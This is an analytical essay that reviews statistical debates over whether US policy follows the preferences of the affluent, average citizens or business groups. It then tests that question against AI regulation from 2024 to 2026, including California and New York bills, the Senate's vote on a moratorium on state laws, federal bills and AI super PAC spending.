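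| Whose support | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each coefficient measures how steeply the chance of adoption rises with support, and zero means that it doesn't rise. All three had a clear relation with policy when tested separately, but the coefficient for average citizens fell almost to zero when they were tested together. With the other groups' views held constant, the estimated chance of adoption was 18% for a change that a fifth of the affluent supported and 45% for one that four-fifths supported. For average citizens, it was about 30% however many were in favour. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens get the policies they want mostly when the affluent happen to want them too.

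Very popular changes usually failed as well. When 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it about 43% of the time.

The model explained only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes, so factors outside it mostly decided whether a proposal was adopted. Low figures are common when the outcome is a yes or no, and they don't make the coefficients wrong. But it is hard to say that any group dominates policy when all groups' preferences together explain so little of what happens.

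Gilens and Page also divided the interest groups into business groups, such as the Chamber of Commerce and the American Bankers Association, and mass-based groups, such as unions and the National Rifle Association. Business groups had a much larger coefficient, but a single business group had roughly as much influence as a single mass-based group. Business had more influence overall because the list included more business groups, some of which Gilens and Page had added.

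### Whether the test could miss real influence

Support for policies at the 50th and 90th income percentiles rises and falls together. The correlation is 0.94, where 1 would be perfect, and it was still 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for polling errors. In 2015 Omar Bashir, then at Princeton University, argued that an analysis could miss real influence when preferences are this similar. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over a fifth of the simulated datasets, Gilens and Page's method gave an estimate of practically zero for average citizens.

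Gilens replied in 2016 that Bashir's simulation was flawed. Bashir had generated about 50,000 datasets and kept the 5% that most resembled the real one. In those datasets, average citizens' wishes had an unusually weak link with policy. Bashir had also converted the simulated outcomes to yes or no, which shrank the true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30. When Gilens left out both steps, the method missed the influence of average citizens in fewer than 1% of datasets.

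Gilens's own rerun was not quite realistic either, because real outcomes are a yes or a no. But even a coefficient of 0.30 is about three standard errors (the typical size of a chance error) above the level that counted as practically zero, so a miss should still be rare and Gilens had the stronger argument.

Bashir's simple counts from the same data are harder to dismiss. Of the changes that at least 80% of median-income Americans supported, 47% happened, compared with 52% of those that at least 80% of affluent Americans supported. When majorities of the two groups took opposite sides, the median-income group got its way 47% of the time. Gilens replied only to the simulation. About four weeks earlier, he and Page had answered their critics in a post on Good Authority, a political science site, calling some of the criticisms sensible and listing five ways in which others were wrong.

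### Who wins when the middle and the rich disagree

Majorities of the middle class and the rich took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the rich won about 53% of these disagreements and the middle class about 47%. They found little evidence that the rich were winning conservative economic policies, such as tax cuts, over the objections of everyone else. The poor did slightly worse than the other two groups, mainly because the middle class and the rich could block policies that only the poor wanted. An online review of the research, *No, capitalist liberal democracies – like the US – are not oligarchies*, uses the 53% figure as one of its main pieces of evidence.

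In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) had already objected to this kind of tally, because a group can get the policies it wants without having influenced them. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, accepted the distinction between influence and agreement, and granted that coincidence could be troubling, but disagreed with Gilens about how often policy matches what the middle class wants.

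Counting only disagreements excludes cases where the middle class gets its way because the rich want the same thing, but the middle class can still get its way because the government does nothing. For example, a government might ignore both groups and make a third of all proposed changes. If the middle class opposed the change in 60 of 100 disagreements and supported it in the other 40, it would get its way in 40 of the 60, because the government did nothing, and in about 13 of the 40, because the government happened to act. It would win about 53 of the 100 with no influence.

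In the real data, the middle class more often wanted things left alone. It should therefore have won more than half the time if the government ignored both groups, but it won only 47%, which suggests a small advantage for the affluent. Chance could explain the whole difference, however, because the margin of error for 185 cases is about seven points and the cases are not fully independent. For example, the full dataset contains at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, and each counts as a separate victory for the wealthy.

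The political scientists Elkjær and Iversen suspect that the rich appear more influential than they are partly because they are better informed. If a recession gives a government good reason to spend more, the opinions of richer people shift first, because they tend to follow economic news more closely. A researcher who compares yearly changes will then find spending moving with the opinions of the rich, even if nobody in government consulted them. Across 21 advanced democracies, short-term changes in spending followed the preferences of the rich, but the long-run level of spending was close to what the middle class wanted. This is reassuring about pensions and taxes, where decades of data exist, but less so about a new technology, because nobody yet knows where policy on it will settle.

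Most studies, in Europe as well as America, find that policy follows the preferences of people with higher incomes more closely, though the gap is usually modest. In 30 European countries, Persson and Sundell found that policy matched the wishes of low-income citizens 53.7% of the time and those of high-income citizens 57.1% of the time. Researchers have found smaller gaps in the United States than in other rich democracies, although America has weaker unions and more money in its politics.

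### How disagreements can hide influence

People on different incomes usually want the same things, so Gilens looked for influence in cases where their preferences differed. His 2005 article and 2012 book relied heavily on proposals for which support at two income levels differed by more than 10 points. This seems sensible, because when both groups want the same thing, it is hard to tell from the outcome which group influenced it.

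Enns argues that this restriction creates Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in each of two data sets shrinks, disappears or reverses in the combined data. In an illustration with four invented proposals, the government gives the poor and the rich equal weight, so a proposal's chance of adoption is the average of their support.

| Proposal | Poor support | Rich support | Chance of adoption | Chance if proposals the rich prefer get 10 points extra |
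|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| D | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The rich support A and B more than the poor do, and C and D less, by 40 points in each case. Poor support for A, B, C and D is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and their chances of adoption are 40%, 60%, 40% and 60%. From A to B, and again from C to D, poor support and the chance of adoption both rise by 20 points, which is a slope of 1.0. But the best single line through all four proposals has a slope of 0.2, because the chance of adoption falls by 20 points from B to C.

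Each extra point of support among the poor adds half a point to the chance of adoption, because the poor make up half of the average. The slope of 1.0 is too high because support among the rich rises by the same 20 points from A to B and from C to D, so the slope includes the effect of their support too. The slope of 0.2 is too low because the proposals the poor like most are ones the rich dislike.

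The slope on rich support is also 0.2, so the combined line so far understates both groups' influence equally. Now suppose that proposals the rich prefer have a 10-point advantage for some other reason, perhaps because business lobbies tend to back them. The last column of the table gives the new chances. Within each pair, the slope is still 1.0 for both groups. Across all four proposals, the slope on poor support falls to zero and the slope on rich support rises to 0.4. Someone who saw only the combined lines would conclude that the government follows the rich and ignores the poor, even though a point of support from either group has the same effect.

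Enns found the conditions for the same paradox in Gilens's data. When the rich support a proposal by over 10 points more than the poor do, rich support can't be below 10% and poor support can't be above 90%. These limits are reversed when the poor support it by over 10 points more. The data also contain more proposals preferred by the rich than by the poor, and those preferred by the rich are more likely to become law. But real proposals overlap far more than the four invented ones, so the paradox could have been too weak to matter.

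### What Enns found in Gilens's data

Gilens had found that policy did not respond to the preferences of the poorest group when they differed from those of the affluent. The estimates were 0.02 for the 10th income percentile and 0.46 for the 90th, where zero means no relation.

Enns first simulated 1,000 datasets that resembled the real one in every measured respect, except that the influence of each group was set to 0.164. Gilens's method estimated the influence of the poor at −0.01 and that of the affluent at 0.49, almost exactly what it had estimated from the real data. Gilens would therefore have found "no influence" for the poor even if the two groups had had equal influence.

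Enns then reanalyzed the real data in two ways. The first was to discard proposals until those the rich preferred and those the poor preferred covered the same range of support. The second was to keep all 723 proposals on which the two groups were more than 10 points apart, but allow for a higher baseline chance of adoption among those the rich preferred.

| Analysis | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
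|---|---|---|
| Gilens's original estimates | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Gilens's method on simulated data with equal influence | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Real data, after matching the ranges of support | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Real data, with a separate starting point for proposals the rich prefer | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The method also gives strange results for other groups. Researchers who applied it to men and women found that policy ignored women's preferences or even moved against them. Women are more than half the population and vote more often than men, so politicians would have taken a large risk by doing this for decades. When Enns applied the method to party supporters, the results implied that federal policy had ignored Democrats and independents for two decades. These results disappeared after the same corrections.

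Enns warns against reading the last two rows of the table as proof that policy responds equally to the poor and the affluent, because another set of simulations produced nearly the same estimates regardless of who had the influence.

| Who really had influence in the simulation | Estimate for the 10th percentile | Estimate for the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
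| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The two income groups' support had a correlation of 0.60 even among proposals on which they were more than 10 points apart. Whichever group the government follows, the other will therefore seem to have influence too. Gilens's data can't show which group American policy follows, so they support neither the original finding nor its opposite.

### The correction behind the 2014 result

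Gilens and Page's 2014 analysis put both income groups into one model with all 1,779 proposals, not just those on which the groups disagreed, so Simpson's paradox doesn't explain its near-zero coefficient for average citizens. Before any correction, the model gave the affluent a coefficient of 1.66 and average citizens −0.93, which would mean that average citizens' support for a change made it less likely. Gilens and Page called these numbers implausible.

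They blamed errors that the two groups' figures shared. For example, a news story that raises support for a proposal in the week of a poll raises the figures for every income group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. To measure the shared error, Gilens compared differently worded questions on the same subject from the same year, and concluded that it made up 17% of the overlap between the middle and the affluent. Removing that 17% produced the published figures of 0.03 and 0.76.

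In a supplement to the article, Enns argues that 17% is too much. Some of the difference between two polls is chance, because each has a different sample, and some is real change of opinion during the year or a real reaction to the wording. In one pair of questions, one asked about making companies' privacy violations a crime and the other about penalties that could put the companies out of business. Support for the harsher penalty was 13 to 16 points lower at every income level, presumably in most cases because people noticed that it was harsher.

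Enns reran the analysis with all 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. In 12% of them, people on low or middle incomes had a clearly positive influence on policy. In another 44%, at least one of those groups had the kind of negative influence that Gilens had called implausible. The other 44% matched the published result. This makes the 2014 finding fragile, but a correction of about the size Gilens chose might still be right, so this criticism is weaker than the one against the 2005 finding.

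### The public compared with business

Since the data can't separate income groups, Enns treated the public as a whole and compared it with organised interests. This comparison is more reliable because public opinion has almost no correlation with the positions of business groups (−0.07) and very little with those of mass-based groups (0.13).

Both the public and the lobbies mattered. Moving public support from the lowest level in the data to the highest multiplied a policy's odds of adoption by about 22. The same change multiplied the odds by about 11 for business groups' positions and by about 3 for mass-based groups' positions. The difference between the public and business could be due to chance, although a version of the analysis that allowed for measurement error put the public's coefficient at almost twice that of business.

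This doesn't prove that politicians acted because the public wanted them to. Presidents campaign for their policies and win voters over, and pollsters ask most about ideas that are already gaining support. But interest groups may also back changes that look likely to pass. The link between public opinion and policy is therefore open to much the same doubts as the link between interest groups and policy, so a reader who accepts that business groups influence policy has no good reason to deny that the public does.

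### Whether the affluent still come out ahead

The article appeared in May 2026. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the political conclusions were really so wrong. He pointed out that Enns also finds a proposal more likely to become law when the affluent like it more than the poor do. Gelman thought people had surely always understood "politicians listen to the rich" as a relative claim.

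Enns answered that the extra chance of adoption probably has another cause, perhaps lobbying or politicians' own opinions. Politicians don't know how far apart income groups are on each proposal, and would have little reason to act on the difference if they did. Enns also doubted that the affluent gain from this extra chance. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted to cut Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, by $700 million. The cut therefore counts as one of the proposals that the affluent "prefer", which pass more often, even though 83% of the affluent opposed it.

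Gelman and Enns may both be right. When the government makes an unpopular cut, a larger share of the poor than of the affluent oppose it, so the outcome is still closer to what the affluent wanted, which fits Gelman's relative claim. But this doesn't explain why the government made the cut, and the fourth premise is a claim about the cause.

The invented proposals show how hard it is to find the cause from numbers like these. With equal weights and the extra 10 points, the chances of adoption were 50, 70, 40 and 60. If the government instead gave the rich 62.5% of the weight and the poor 37.5%, with no extra 10 points, the chances would be 45, 65, 35 and 55. All four proposals would be five points less likely to pass, but every slope would be the same. In both cases the poor influence policy, even though the combined line for them is flat.

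Gelman also found it hard to believe that influence doesn't rise a great deal between the 90th percentile and the top. Enns agreed, but said a study of the 90th percentile can't show this. Enns thanks Gilens, among others, for comments on the article, and Gilens does not seem to have published a reply.

Enns thinks the older finding may have done some harm. In an interview with the podcast Strength In Numbers, Enns argued that people who wrongly believe their government ignores them are less likely to take part in politics. A voter who thinks Congress listens only to the rich has little reason to write to a senator about AI.

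### Why most proposals fail

A third of the proposed policy changes in Gilens's data happened within four years, and fewer than half of the very popular ones did. Political scientists call this tendency to keep existing policy, even when most people want to change it, status quo bias. In the United States, a new law must get through both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and past the president. Any of them can stop a bill, and a bill can also fail without anyone voting against it because the calendar is crowded.

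Status quo bias favours whoever is content with current law, not the rich in particular. It frustrated the affluent almost as often as it frustrated median earners, and when the two groups disagreed, it tended to help median earners, who more often wanted no change. On a tax cut, it might help the middle class. On the pace of AI development, it mostly helps people who want no new federal rules, because companies can already train and release a model without a licence.

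From 1981 to 2002, more than half of proposals with 80% public support were not adopted within four years. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 65% of voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models, so such a proposal would probably fail even if AI companies employed no lobbyists. Federal inaction would be evidence of the companies' influence only if it went beyond this usual rate of failure, which will be hard to show for a single issue when the four years have barely started.

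Pensions stay roughly as they were if Congress leaves pension law alone, but if it leaves AI law alone, the companies go on speeding up. The gap between the pace of development and what the public wants can therefore grow without any change in policy or opinion. Under Gilens's method, this would count as the government doing nothing.

The obstacles to passing federal laws can also work against AI companies. If the industry wants Congress to override state AI laws, it needs a new federal law.

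### What carries over to AI

The affluent in Gilens's data are households around the 90th percentile of income, which was about $155,400 in 2022. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn roughly that much together. The founders and investors who would gain billions from faster AI are a different group, too few to show up in an ordinary poll of a thousand people.

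Page, Bartels and Seawright surveyed the very rich in and around Chicago in 2011. Respondents had about $14 million in wealth on average, and across 66 questions their policy views had a correlation of 0.67 with the general public's. Enns shows that the views of people at the 90th percentile can't closely match those of the very rich, because they have a correlation of 0.94 with the median earner's. Given these two figures, the correlation between the views of the 90th percentile and those of the very rich could be at most about 0.88. The exact limit is uncertain because the questions in the Chicago survey differed from Gilens's, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Nobody has measured how American policy responds to billionaires, and research on the 90th percentile doesn't settle how much influence billionaires have over AI.

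The finding about business groups is much closer to the fourth premise, and the critics have not overturned it. In the 2014 analysis and in Enns's, the positions of organised interests predicted policy even after allowing for public opinion. An AI company lobbying against a licensing law is doing what those groups did. But Bashir's point about numbers also applies. If a business group and a mass-based group have about the same influence, the balance on AI depends partly on how many of each take part.

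The data are old, which makes it harder to say how strong the effect is now. The last questions date from 2002, eight years before court rulings allowed super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. A rich industry can now spend in ways it could not when Congress considered the proposals Gilens studied. Public opinion may also matter more or less now than it did when the two parties were closer together.

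The data are also limited because pollsters mostly ask about proposals that people have heard of. Polls will rarely cover a clause that decides which models need testing or how an agency defines a dangerous capability, and the public can hardly influence a decision it doesn't know about. Proposals that an industry kept off the agenda are missing too. Both gaps suggest that business had more influence than the coefficients imply, at least on technical questions.

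The evidence supports a weaker version of the argument's fourth premise. Organised business and the public both pull policy towards what they want, and the public's influence looks at least comparable on issues visible enough for pollsters to ask about. If that holds for AI, lobbying by AI companies would lead to policy that allows faster development than the majority wants, but the majority would still have influence. On a prominent question like compulsory testing, the gap between policy and majority opinion might be small once Congress gets round to a vote, though it would probably be wider in the details of the law.

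## AI policy from 2024 to 2026 checked against the prediction

The five-step argument implies that AI policy will allow faster development than the majority wants. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators, governors and the president made enough decisions about AI to test this prediction roughly. Those decisions also help show why it might come true. If the industry controls AI policy, it should win whether or not voters are paying attention. If its influence shrinks as voters pay more attention, it should lose prominent fights and do better on the details. If governments mostly do nothing, the side that needs a new law, which is sometimes the industry, should usually lose.

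### California and New York

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have been the strictest AI safety law in the country. As first written, it required developers to test their most powerful models before release and certify that the models lacked hazardous capabilities (Lima-Strong 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). The version the legislature passed covered models costing over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm, file safety plans with the state attorney general, and be able to switch the models off. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm.

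Both sides included people from inside and outside the AI industry. Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, supported it, as did more than 125 people in film, television and music who signed a letter to the governor. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, released an AI-generated rock song calling for a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom told the newspaper that a decision like this depends on "who the last person on the call was".

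Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and he wanted any law to be based on evidence of what AI can do. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him, saying the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

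Wiener replied that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. One of the bill's co-sponsors blamed "the deep pocketed tech industry" and said most voters wanted leaders to put AI safety first. Both statements appear in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Wiener's office.

Newsom's approval of SB 53 makes it hard to believe that his main objection to the vetoed bill was its focus on large models. He signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties fall on developers that train models above a set amount of computing and earn more than $500 million a year, so it too leaves out smaller models. The larger change was in what the companies have to do. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers,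 or face fines (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), but SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a release.

Newsom followed through on the request for evidence after the veto by asking a group of researchers to recommend rules, and Wiener amended SB 53 to match their report more closely. Newsom also began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor in that position might protect the industry's jobs and tax payments without being lobbied. Callander counts employment as one source of an industry's political power, so this would still be industry influence, but it would not appear in records of lobbying or contributions.

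New York's legislature passed a frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word. After months of talks, she reached a compromise with the sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, and signed the bill on 19 December 2025. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the terms.

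| | RAISE Act as the legislature passed it | Hochul's proposal, based on SB 53 | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies the law covers | Set by computing cost | Set by revenue | Set by revenue |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When a company must report | Also when it believes a threat is imminent | Only after a definite incident | Also when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred |
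| Models the developer finds unsafe | No release | No ban | A warning in the safety plan |

The sponsors won back the reporting deadline, a new oversight office and stricter wording about safety plans. Developers must now explain how they will "handle" risks, where Hochul's text said "approach". The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the computing threshold, which would have covered Chinese developers and well-funded start-ups with little revenue.

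Industry groups preferred this result to the original. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York technology companies, called the alignment with California's law a positive step. State Senator Andrew Gounardes also claimed victory, despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms", in his office's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

These two states provide the clearest evidence of industry influence in the whole period. Status quo bias can't explain the outcomes, because both legislatures had already passed their bills and only the governor's signature remained. Each bill contained a provision that could have delayed or prevented the release of a dangerous model, and each governor got rid of it. That provision was the part most likely to slow AI down, and polls suggest the median voter would choose something close to it. The industry did not get its first choice either, since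 Newsom signed SB 53, which some trade groups had also asked him to veto.

### The vote on state AI laws

While states were writing these laws, the larger companies asked Congress to override them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Google also supported taking the power to regulate AI away from the states, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill.

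In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a condition for federal money. The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal mentions a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, while the office of Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote of $42 billion for rural broadband.

The opposition was unusually broad. It included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress, including Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

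Cruz tried to save the measure by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including Tennessee's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the ban. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!", as The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

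The vote makes the Senate look much more united against the ban than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was certain to lose, and other supporters presumably did the same. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes a children's advocate who thought that, only hours earlier, the ban might have survived. Cruz said that the compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

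A few companies with a great deal at stake lost despite the president's support, which counts against the idea that industry controls AI policy. But their defeat doesn't show that voters beat them, because most of the winners were organised too. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and Nashville's music industry was defending its singers. Olson expected an industry to do best when no other group has organised on the same issue, and this time many had.

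The industry was also the side asking for a change. A bill to preempt state laws faces the same obstacles as a bill to regulate AI companies, so the vote fits the explanation based on inaction about as well as the one based on salience.

### An executive order and two lawsuits

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that pursued by other means much of what the Senate had rejected. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but it can tell federal agencies to sue the state or withhold money from it. The text appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gives the agencies several tasks:

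- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and had to bar the states concerned from some federal broadband money.
- White House advisers had to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state rules, leaving alone those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI.

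The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, according to the Justice Department memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, whose law was the only one the order had singled out, as Axios noted in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Musk had supported SB 1047 in 2024, so a company's attitude to state regulation can depend a lot on the specific law.

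In August the Justice Department also backed xAI in its fight against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not decide whether the ban violates free speech. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's page on *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

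Neither of these state laws has much to do with how fast frontier AI advances. Colorado's concerns discrimination by software used for decisions such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring. The threat of a lawsuit may have discouraged other states from acting, but it didn't stop the states that mattered most to frontier developers. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill the following spring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

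The order still shows that the industry can get something from the White House, without a vote, that it failed to get from Congress. But Trump already wanted the United States to win an AI race, so it is hard to say how much the companies influenced the order. Opposing the administration can also hurt a firm. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a security risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract talks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

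### Federal bills in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft law on 4 June. It would ban state rules on model development for three years and, in exchange, impose duties on AI companies. States could still regulate how people use AI. Developers earning over $500 million a year would have to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

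The draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the law applied to start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies, while the draft would require such reports only from the largest. So small developers, who have the least money to lobby, would have been among those to benefit from that part of preemption.

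Groups from industry, labour and civil society all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far to govern frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

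The sponsors changed it quickly. On 21 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, under which independent organisations would assess developers and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the assessors were still independent of the AI industry (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). That clause responds directly to the danger of regulatory capture.

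The bill kept preemption. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the bill, praised its uniform national standards (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the bill better than the June draft but objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). Trahan's office had promised whistleblower standards in June. The bill therefore gained a conspicuous emergency power and seems to have lost a less visible safeguard, as one would expect if influence is strongest where few people look. One clause is weak evidence, though, and the sponsors may have dropped it for other reasons.

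In the Senate, Cruz spent the late summer negotiating with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under their draft, a company whose model the government blocked as unsafe could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI planned before the August recess. Cruz, who had earlier sought a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, was now discussing a federal power to keep models off the market, though the draft still preempted state law.

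None of this became law. As the Senate began its last week of work before the midterms, the only AI measure it could plausibly pass was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Some Democratic proposals in November, after the elections, would have let states keep rules stronger than the federal ones. That would make a federal law a minimum again and remove the main thing the companies hoped to get from it.

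When the 2026 bills failed, companies did not get preemption, and voters who wanted compulsory testing did not get it. The failure hurt the companies much less, because they could keep training and releasing models in the meantime.

### The European Union and Britain

Europe offers a useful comparison because new AI rules were already due to take effect there unless lawmakers acted. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit decisions were due to meet strict requirements from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements to as late as December 2027, and lawmakers agreed to a delay.

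Large European companies had asked for a postponement, so in this case industry succeeded in changing the status quo. Its case was stronger because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and because governments worried about falling behind the United States and China. The delay does not cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. It will probably affect how fast European firms adopt AI more than how fast frontier developers advance it.

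Britain followed the American pattern. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The bill has stalled, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that this was partly because ministers wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration. The two cases suggest that inaction alone doesn't explain AI policy, since the status quo lasted where it suited the companies, and they got some of it changed where it didn't.

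### What the election money bought

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, also gave large sums. The rival network, Public First, draws much of its support from Anthropic and favours stronger safeguards. Each network has a Republican arm and a Democratic arm, as Stan (2026) describes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

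*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the super PAC network $1 million. Much of the organised money for restraint therefore came from people who build the technology. They may sincerely fear it, and they may also expect to cope with strict rules better than their smaller rivals, though either motive would lead to much the same donations.

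AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch. That averages about $1.2 million per seat, but the spending was very uneven. Sledge calculates from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate.

The candidate was Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's slightly higher figures. Nearly twice as much AI money was spent for Bores as against him, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

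Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, who lost, but the seat did not go to a supporter of light regulation. The group may also have wanted to influence politicians elsewhere. Sledge explains that the AI networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding allies and punishing opponents, in the hope that other politicians would take note. A member of Congress who has never received a dollar from either network might still avoid writing a bill like RAISE after seeing what happened to Bores. But Lasher evidently thought that supporting AI safety would win votes in the same contest, so the threat can't have been very frightening in that district.

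The networks then pulled back. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance specialists told him the reason was public anger over data centres and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

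The results are weaker evidence against the industry's campaign against regulation than Public First suggested when it called them a crushing blow. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including those whom Public First had supported. Democrats gained control of both chambers that night, and a general swing against Republicans would explain these losses even if AI had no effect on the vote. Voters also rejected data centres in almost every local ballot, but those votes were not about frontier models.

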